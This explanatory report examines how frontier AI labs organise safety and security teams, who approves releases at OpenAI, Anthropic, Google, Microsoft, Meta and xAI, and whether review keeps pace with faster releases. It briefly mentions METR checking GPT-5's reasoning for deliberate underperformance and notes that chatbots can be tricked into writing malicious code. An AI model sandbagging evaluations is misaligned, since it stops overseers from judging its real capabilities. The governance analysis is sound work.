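# Where AI companies place their safety and security teams, and whether advisory review keeps up with releases

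## What does it mean for a safety or security team to sit inside or outside a product organisation?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety staff to reduce the harm those models could do and security staff to protect the models from attack. Each lab also has a product organisation, which builds and ships models or products and whose managers are judged on shipping them. Some companies place safety and security staff inside that organisation. Others keep them in a separate function that reviews the work and gives advice, sometimes with the power to stop a release. The usual argument for separation is that people object more freely when the launch is not their own manager's project. The usual argument against it is that outsiders hear about problems late, and that labs release models too often for a late review to catch up. In practice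 companies mix the two arrangements, although both arguments treat them as alternatives.

### Safety teams and security teams

A safety team assesses and reduces the harm a model could cause through misuse, error or unintended behaviour. Before a release, it might ask the model several hundred medical questions and count the answers that would injure a patient who followed them. A security team protects the company's models, systems, code and data from attack, theft and misuse. It might try to copy the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) off the company's servers with a borrowed password, to see whether anyone notices.

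*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines safety as concerning unintended harm, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice that a user relies on, and security as concerning deliberate attacks, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental damage. But an attacker can alter the message and recompute the checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. The two kinds of threat require different tools and largely different specialists.

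Misuse falls between safety and security. Lin and colleagues treat tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code as a security matter because the person doing it is an attacker, but they point out that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. They also concede that people in the field use both words inconsistently. Two labs with identically named safety teams may therefore have assigned misuse work to different people.

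### Five separate choices

Hansen (2020), writing as Google's vice-president of security engineering in *Introducing our new book "Building Secure and Reliable Systems"*, said he had seen companies of all sizes struggle with whether security should be centralised or federated, independent or embedded, and operational or consultative. He lists these as separate questions, and asking whether a safety or security team sits "inside or outside" a product organisation combines at least five: who the team reports to, where its staff work, when it becomes involved, who pays for it, and what it can do about a release it thinks unsafe.

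The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a team's priorities, budget and pay. Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues say they have seen heads of security report to almost every senior executive, from the chief executive and the finance chief to the general counsel (*Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, a chapter of the book Hansen introduces). They don't call any arrangement right or wrong. Google's central security group is a peer of product engineering, under a vice-president who is a senior leader within engineering. They credit this arrangement with making security an ally of the engineers while leaving it independent enough to raise problems. OpenAI chose a different reporting line in July 2026, when it merged safety and research under a new vice-president role, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

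Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Their jobs overlap with those of a frontier lab's safety team, though many dealt with fairness or explainability. Some of the teams sat within product or engineering groups, beside the people who ran machine-learning infrastructure or internal tools. These teams could see what the product teams were planning and set their own quarterly goals around upcoming risks, but they had no authority over the products. One interviewee had worked on a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members had to search the company for products to work on.

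The timing of reviews varies just as much. Adkins and colleagues list a design review at the start of a project, audits while engineers build the product, and testing by an independent person. Review is downstream when it starts only after a model or feature is largely finished. Teams are strongly tempted to leave security until late because, as Google staff write in the same book's chapter on culture, postponing it appears to speed up the early work.

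A central team can be involved from the start and have real power. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes central AI governance teams, at technology and consulting firms, that decide which AI ideas their companies should pursue. But an applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that product groups had brought the same team in at different stages on different projects, and had let it see more of some projects than of others.

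A head of product who pays for the safety team can also shrink it after an expensive objection. A separate budget removes that threat, but reviewers still need someone in the product group to spend hours answering questions and granting access. Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* often ended up working with whichever product teams had the time and a personal interest. Five of the 26 interviewees were contractors or volunteers, and some people in that position were filling essential roles that their companies had not properly funded.

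Finally, teams differ in their power over releases. An advisory team can only make recommendations. A team with the power to delay can hold a release until somebody fixes a fault or a senior person overrules the team, and a team with a veto can stop the release outright. Companies often attach such powers to a launch gate, a check that a model or feature must pass before release. Adkins and colleagues warn that the same failures will recur if an isolated team cannot require other teams to make changes. In the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, ethics staff without authority got changes made by presenting them as regulatory compliance or product quality, and concerns that fitted neither description tended to have no effect.

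### Two invented companies

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each sell a coding assistant and release a new version every month. Their safety teams are equal in size and skill.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to | a committee of the board | the head of public policy |
| Staff work | among the engineers, with full access to code | in a separate office, without access to code |
| Becomes involved | when engineers plan the new version | one week before launch |
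| Paid from | a budget the board sets | the policy department's budget |
| Can | hold a release until the board committee decides | write a memo |

Both assistants sometimes misread an instruction and delete a user's files. At Alder, a safety engineer notices this in an early test and tells the colleague who wrote the code, who fixes it that afternoon. If the head of product had refused the fix, the safety engineer could have held the release and gone to the board committee. The head of product has no say over that engineer's pay. Birch's team receives the finished assistant on a Monday, finds the fault on Wednesday and sends its memo on Thursday. Birch's head of product reads the memo and launches the assistant on Friday.

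Alder's team sits and works day to day inside the product organisation but reports outside it. Birch's team is outside in all these respects and changes nothing. Calling Alder's team "embedded" and Birch's "independent" would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone trying to guess which company ships the safer product.

The choices also affect one another. If Birch's team had a veto and nothing else changed, each month it would have to either block a finished product on a few days' evidence or let it ship. If Alder's safety budget moved to the head of product, the right to go to the board would become risky to use. Alder also has a weakness that no reporting line removes, because engineers who share a room and a deadline for a year may come to see risks the way their colleagues do.

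### Embedded, central and mixed forms

Companies combine the five choices in a few recognisable forms. An embedded team is made up of safety or security staff who work within a product or research group, while a central team serves the whole company from outside those groups. Some companies call these teams "vertical" and "horizontal" instead. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) draws on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at one multinational technology company. They belonged either to vertical teams, which worked on a single product or initiative, or to horizontal teams, which provided a shared resource or oversight across many.

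Embedded staff know their product well. Central staff can apply one standard everywhere and notice when two products share a flaw, but they have to understand many products. Adkins and colleagues give the example of a company with six products, each behind 20 firewalls. If a central team maintains all 120 firewalls, its members need detailed knowledge of all six products, and delays and errors follow. Adkins and colleagues also describe an alternative, in which the central team runs an automated system that checks and applies the changes each product team proposes. The central team keeps control of the rules, and the people who know the product do the routine work.

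Most large companies probably use a mixed arrangement. Hansen describes a range from fully central security departments, some with thousands of employees, to specialists spread among the business units, with committees and part-time representatives in between. Google uses several forms at once. Its central team reviews designs, carries out audits and sets company-wide policy. Individual product groups have a security champion, a developer who takes on security duties within their own team. A respected senior engineer does this job at first, but as the product grows more complex, it passes to a director or vice-president who can decide between a launch date and a security fix. Android and Chrome have their own security teams, which set product-specific standards and run the reviews. The Android security team is part of the Android engineering organisation, whose work it reviews.

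Google staff wrote this account of what has worked at Google, and they give no figures comparing one form with another. They warn that the arrangement may not suit a bank or a public utility, where other people have a stake in who is accountable for security.

### The three lines model

Banks and other regulated companies have standard terms for dividing these duties, taken from the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body. In the IIA's 2020 position paper, updated in September 2024, people in first-line roles deliver products and services to customers and manage the risks of doing so. People in second-line roles help manage those risks by supplying expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, an in-house function that answers to the board and checks whether the controls work. The roles need not match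 departments, and one team, or even one person, may have both first-line and second-line duties. A second-line head may report directly to the board, but the IIA regards such roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because their advice and challenge are part of how management decides. Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of those decisions.

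Holding a release is a management decision, so the safety team at Alder, one of the invented companies, cannot also be the independent check on how well Alder controls its releases, even with direct access to the board. Someone else has to audit those controls, though the auditors would not need to keep their distance from the engineers. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) notes that independence from management does not mean complete isolation.

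The IIA has replaced the 2020 paper with a version dated 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, says the new version keeps the core structure and expands on accountability, independence and coordination. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, asks where an information security department belongs, given that it operates controls itself (first-line work) and also advises and challenges others (second-line work). He doubts that the model changes any decision a board would make. The difficulty he raises is not new, since the 2020 paper already allowed one team to hold both roles. Because of it, placing a team in the "second line" settles very little about where the team sits, its budget or its power to stop a launch.

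### What "keeping up" means

The complaint that safety review cannot keep up with releases could mean several things. Four quantities make it testable:

- the time a review takes, from the request to the decision;
- the share of releases that reviewers examine before launch;
- the share of their objections that change a release;
- the harm that comes to light afterwards.

Suppose a lab ships 40 releases in a year. Reviewers examine 30 of them (75%) before launch, and a typical review takes four days. Five of their 20 objections (25%) lead to a change. After launch, users find six serious faults, four of them in releases the reviewers had passed. Someone who looked only at the review time would think the lab was doing well.

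Speed is the easiest of the four to measure, and the easiest to improve by reviewing less thoroughly. Reviewers can finish sooner by reading the product group's own summary instead of testing the model, by testing an early version that differs from the one customers get, or by leaving out whatever is hard to examine. An applied researcher told Ahlawat and colleagues that some things could not yet be audited because data were scarce or the timeline too short. A review that skips them will be quick, and its record may look complete. Review time also needs to be compared with the release cycle, the time from one release to the next. A three-week review fits easily into the schedule of a company that releases twice a year, but it is longer than the whole cycle at a company that releases every two weeks.

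The other measures can also mislead. Adkins and colleagues warn of "silent launches", in which product teams release something quietly to avoid a security team they see as an obstacle. A company that counts only the launches its reviewers knew about will report nearly full coverage. Adkins and colleagues also describe security teams that cannot raise serious issues because the company puts launches first. Reviewers in that position may learn to object only when they expect to win, so the share of successful objections rises as the review gets weaker. The measures can also understate a team's work. Alder's engineer dealt with the file-deletion fault in a conversation and nobody recorded an objection, so the team's most useful work of the month appears in no statistic.

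Harm found after release is the measure closest to what people care about, but it arrives late and depends on somebody looking for it. A lab that barely monitors its products will find little harm. For rare and very severe harms, several years without an incident are weak evidence that the reviews were good.

Published research offers few such counts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this kind of work in companies. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews work well for learning why a reviewer kept quiet but poorly for counting unreviewed releases.

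## Where do the frontier labs put these teams now?

The frontier labs publish more about who approves a release than about who manages their safety staff. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it together. OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a vice-president of research and safety since July 2026, but the public knows this from a staff memo that reached the press, and the company had already rearranged those teams several times. The arrangements at the other four companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, are harder to determine.

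### OpenAI's reorganisations

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team never got that computing power, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

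Superalignment was one of several groups at OpenAI. When the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that same month, the company listed four separate heads: Aleksander Madry for preparedness, Lilian Weng for safety systems, John Schulman for alignment science and Matt Knight for security. Within six months OpenAI had moved Madry to work on AI reasoning, and Schulman and Weng had left. Research and daily operations were also separate. OpenAI (2025) described "platform" safety teams that write the usage policies, watch how people use the models, act against violations and pass what they learn to "upstream" safety teams.

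OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team next. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, the technology OpenAI is trying to build. OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other departments. Around the same time, it said in an update on its safety practices that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to tie them more closely together.

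A team called Mission Alignment started that autumn. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes it as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months, in February 2026, and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

Until March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, oversaw both safety and security directly. He then gave up both, telling staff he would concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, The Information reported. The two functions were reportedly split, with safety going to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president.

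In July 2026 Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. Chen said the aim was to involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web, critics of the merger think a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately.

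More people left OpenAI over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Achiam; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Several commercial executives left at about the same time. One of Axios' sources described the wider run of departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. If that is right, the safety exits were part of a company-wide change rather than a judgment on safety work. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams working to align OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

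Much of the work seems to have carried on under new managers, so the end of a named team is weak evidence that its work stopped. The loss of a particular person may matter more. An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If this one person's opinion is right, an organisation chart from early 2024, showing four heads side by side, would have been badly misleading.

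### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in 2023 to find out whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI made the team responsible for research, testing, monitoring and forecasting, and for combining the results in regular reports. The team was also meant to collect recommendations from other groups, such as security and policy research.

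The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July. According to the newspaper's report, as summarized in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

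OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin, who later said it was a mistake not to ask OpenAI for comment before publishing, points out that in both accounts different senior people are responsible for different risks.

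Constantin and OpenAI disagree about whether those people still make up a team. Constantin worries that no single team has the whole picture any more. By OpenAI's account, Jain has it, since all three leaders report to her and their subjects are the same three that OpenAI's current framework tracks. But Jain also runs the rest of safety, and OpenAI didn't mention in its statement anyone below her whose job is to combine the three assessments.

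A similar question came up in 2025. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then head of Preparedness, stepped down that spring to become an intern on a healthcare team, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, again listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. OpenAI could probably settle most of the disagreement by saying whether anyone holds that post today and who now writes the combined reports.

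### What the Safety Advisory Group can and cannot decide

Test results at OpenAI go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), regardless of who does the testing. The SAG is a committee drawn from several parts of the company, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its members internal safety leaders. Its rules are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

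Each of the three tracked risks has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping people with only basic training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it opens up a new kind of route. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys them, and Critical models need them during development too.

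Suppose a new model does well on an automated test about troubleshooting laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's procedure then has these steps:

1. Staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG.
2. The SAG decides that the model has crossed the High threshold, decides that it hasn't, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.
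3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works and the risk that remains.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or different release conditions.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the decision.

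Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendation and accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG taking part, since under the framework the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The SAG is therefore an advisory structure, in the terms used earlier, and a model it opposes will go out if leadership wants to release it and the board doesn't step in.

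The SAG does decide some questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how each kind of harm could come about, and in ambiguous cases it makes the final decision on whether the framework applies to a release. The framework covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers a minor update only if the model's capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. If the SAG rules that an update is out of scope, nobody has to write either report, and leadership receives no recommendation to accept or reject.

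Outsiders can see little of how the group works. The framework doesn't list the group's members. Agarwal chaired it in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". She left OpenAI in July 2026. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind its decision but not the SAG's recommendation, though employees can ask for a summary. Outsiders therefore have no regular way to count how often leadership has overruled the group. One former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised", so the procedures may have been hard to follow even inside the company.

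These rules are due to change. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and for launch decisions that document simply refers to the 2025 rules. It adds one body, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company called the older framework the foundation of its approach. Less than three months later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the older framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still applying the older framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model as the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

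The rewrite may move some decisions earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It was still working on a framework to put this into practice. If the SAG or some other body reviews that documentation, it will be judging models months before launch.

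### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The policy makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying it out. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and handles reports of violations.

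The policy doesn't name the RSO. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He was one of the people leading the company's research, not a full-time inspector separate from it.

Most decisions under the current policy are tied to a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and people outside the company usually comment too. The chief executive and the RSO approve the final report and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint board members.

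Anthropic's board and trust must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the RSO, if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already about as dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, treats this as a special case with additional oversight. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and remain more cautious than the competitor, but the same people would make the decision as in any other case.

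The RSO has a stronger formal position than the SAG. OpenAI's leadership can act without the SAG, whereas at Anthropic the RSO's approval is part of the decision. On paper, an RSO could hold up a release by refusing to approve it. But the policy's procedures have no rule for resolving a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive, and an RSO who always agreed with the chief executive would add no check. The policy also doesn't specify who the RSO reports to. To protect staff who want to complain, it lets them go to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO, and it requires that complaints about the RSO's own conduct go to at least one board member.

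Anthropic doesn't write a new Risk Report for every model, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish. Other releases can rely on earlier work. Tying the most thorough reviews to jumps in capability makes them easier to keep up with, but someone has to judge correctly each time whether a new model is a significant jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the review before Anthropic deploys a model internally, and another in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

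Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. In April, Anthropic (2026) amended the policy so that the trust can also ask for a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They are free to disagree, but they cannot stop a release, and the company may have made its decision before they finish reading.

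Anthropic also checks whether it follows its own policy, through an internal review and, about once a year, a third-party review. The third party reviews only procedure, not the quality of the decisions. An internal review in 2024 found, among other lapses, that staff had completed one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed testing. Critics could fairly call this loosening a rule after breaking it, but the lapse was small, and rushed tests can miss what a model can do.

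Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The first, version 3.0, ended the company's earlier commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board therefore has more control over the policy than over most individual releases, which it hears about only after the decision.

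The chief executive can also go further than the policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic didn't need to amend its policy to do this, because since April the policy has explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

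None of this shows where Anthropic's safety and security teams sit, because the policy assigns decisions, not reporting lines. The company has published a little more about security. Its plans from October 2024 included an Executive Risk Council, with senior executives as sponsors, to oversee the security programmes, and a requirement that the security team review infrastructure changes. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding.

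### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The arrangements at the other four companies are less certain. The information below comes mostly from framework documents dated 2025, and any of these companies may have changed its structure since.

In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the company's responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, which trains its main models. He said the move would put them closer to where Google builds and scales those models. In the same reorganisation, he moved other responsibility teams into the company's central Trust and Safety group.

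The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, that might review the plan for a model with dangerous capabilities. Such a model could go on general release only after the "appropriate" corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) On paper, this rule is stricter than OpenAI's because it makes the reviewers' approval a condition of release, but the framework didn't specify which body was the appropriate one.

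At Microsoft, a central Office of Responsible AI sets rules for the whole company. The office developed within legal and corporate affairs, not engineering. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, staff send their assessment of a model and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. For security, Microsoft instead assigns deputy security chiefs to the product divisions.

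Microsoft used to have a second responsible AI group, ethics and society, which helped product teams apply the central office's principles to their designs. The newsletter Platformer reported that this team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 and kept the central office. The layoffs removed the people who worked most closely with designers, but the company's written rules stayed in place.

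Meta, by contrast, split up its central responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of the members into its generative AI product group and others into AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, research and product teams review the risks that remain in a model, with specialists from other fields where necessary. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for further tests or safeguards.

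xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, is the least clear of the six. Its risk management framework of 2025 provided for "risk owners", individuals responsible for dealing with particular risks. It is unclear who makes the final decision on a release, or who the safety staff have reported to since the merger.

The table sets out these formal positions, not how much influence each team has.

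| Company | Who safety staff report to | Who reviews a model | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vice-president of research and safety (since July 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | Not set out in its policy | Internal specialists; outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the trust if marginal risk is central |
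| Google | Google DeepMind for some teams, Trust and Safety for others (2024) | Internal councils (2025) | The "appropriate" governance body (2025) |
| Microsoft | Central office on the legal and corporate affairs side | Staff who assess the model and make a recommendation (2025) | Executive officers or their delegates (2025) |
| Meta | Product and infrastructure groups (2023) | Research and product teams, with other specialists (2025) | A leadership team (2025) |
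| xAI | Unclear | "Risk owners" for particular risks (2025) | Unclear |

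## Why might review at the end of development fall behind?

Arguments for moving safety staff into research or product groups often start with the pace of releases. A lab that releases models more often needs more reviews, and if it doesn't add reviewers at the same rate, they fall behind or do less on each model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, cited faster releases when he merged safety with research in July 2026. According to *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), he told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles "have come down greatly in turn". He wrote that the company therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

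In a separate statement to Wired, Chen proposed a remedy, which was to give safety work an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". He was defending a reorganisation he had just carried out, and the quoted passages contain no figures. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI simply wanted fewer obstacles to its launches, though it raised the possibility.

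To get from Chen's problem to a general case against downstream review, four things have to be true:

- labs release models more often than they used to;
- their capacity to review models grows more slowly;
- a fault costs more to fix when reviewers find it late;
- launch dates are fixed, so a review that runs out of time becomes shallower, not longer.

### How often the labs release models

Dated release lists support Chen's point about pace, at least for the labs' main models. The OpenAI and Claude dates below come from endoflife.date, a site where volunteers track software versions. Its OpenAI list covers stable models in the company's API, the interface that lets other companies' programs use them. Its Claude dates match Anthropic's *Release notes* where the two overlap. Google publishes its own changelog.

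| Models | Period | Weeks from each release to the next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 34, 27 |
| GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | August 2025 to November 2026 | 14, 4, 12, 7, 11, 8, 11 |
| Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | May 2025 to September 2026 | 11, 16, 10, 10, 6, 8, 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | May to September 2026 | 9, 3, 3 |

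OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from about 30 weeks to nine and a half. The table omits the period between GPT-4o and GPT-5 because OpenAI was then releasing two series of models side by side, and the gaps depend on which series is counted. Anthropic launched new Claude models on four dates in 2024, six in 2025 and twelve in 2026 up to late November.

OpenAI's flagship model changes much more often than it did in 2023, but the total number of models to review has hardly grown over the past year. Between 1 January and 19 November 2026, the company added 38 stable models to its API, including small, image and speech models, only slightly more than in the same period of 2025. It released them on 24 separate days, up from 18.

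Not every product line has sped up. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and had not added another Pro model to its API by early September, 28 weeks later. Google announced its next frontier model on 13 October, in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Constellation Research wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the company had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. That fits with Chen's memo if OpenAI had sped up but was still slower than its competitors.

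More frequent releases mean more work for reviewers, even if each one is smaller. If a lab splits one large upgrade into three, reviewers see about the same amount of new behaviour over the year, but they have to repeat their tests for each release because a small change to a model can break a safeguard that worked on the previous version.

### Whether review capacity has kept pace

This is the hardest of the four claims to check. Testing it properly would require knowing how many reviewers each lab had over several years and how many hours they spent on each model. Labs don't routinely publish either figure.

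Some indirect evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine assessments in 2025, three of them done without the developer's involvement. It lists two from January to 22 September 2026, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Over the same months, Anthropic alone launched models on nine dates.

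METR is a small outside group that depends on companies for access, so its output is a poor guide to how much a lab's own staff can do. It may also have chosen to do fewer, deeper assessments. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called its work on GPT-5 a big step forward, but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. If each model takes longer to assess than the last, a team of constant size can complete fewer reviews a year, so it could fall behind even if the number of releases stays the same. Automation reduces the time needed, and METR already used AI to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

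### What four weeks take out of a release cycle

Four weeks is a reasonable guess at how long a thorough review of a new frontier model takes. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes two documents that give about that figure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, says at least 20 are often necessary for "substantially novel systems". In practice the time varies. METR got access to GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released it in February 2025, and had four weeks with GPT-5 that August.

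A four-week review takes up 15% of a 26-week cycle but 67% of a six-week cycle, where it leaves developers two weeks instead of 22. Both cycle lengths are realistic, since OpenAI released GPT-4o 27 weeks after GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7. At OpenAI's recent average of nine and a half weeks, the review would take up 42% of the cycle. Recent Gemini Flash models came out three weeks apart, so a four-week review of one would still be running when the next came out.

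These percentages are based on the assumptions that reviewers need the finished model and that developers wait for them, but neither has to be true. Developers can avoid losing two thirds of the cycle by starting the next model while reviewers examine the last one. The 67% is then the share of the reviewers' time that one series of models takes up. One team can handle that, but two such series would take 133% of its time, and Anthropic sells models under the Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku names.

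### Why a nearly full team is slow

A team can also become slow while it still has some spare capacity. Suppose a central team handles the smaller reviews, for new features and minor updates, and can finish ten a month. If requests come in at random, the simplest model in queueing theory, known as M/M/1, gives the average time from request to decision:

average time in months = 1 / (reviews the team can finish per month − requests per month)

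| Requests per month | Average time to a decision | Part of that spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 months | 0.4 months |
| 9 | 1 month | 0.9 months |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 1.9 months |
| 12 | no stable average: the backlog grows by two a month | |

When requests rise from 8 a month to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, decisions take four times as long. The review itself takes a tenth of a month, about three days, in every case, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. A team can't save spare time from a quiet week for a busy one, and the closer it runs to its limit, the longer it needs to clear the backlog from each busy spell. At 12 requests a month, the team never catches up, and after six months 12 extra requests are waiting, which is more than a month's work.

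The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the team takes them in order, one at a time, with none withdrawn. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The figures are long-run averages, so a team that has only just become busy will do better for a while.

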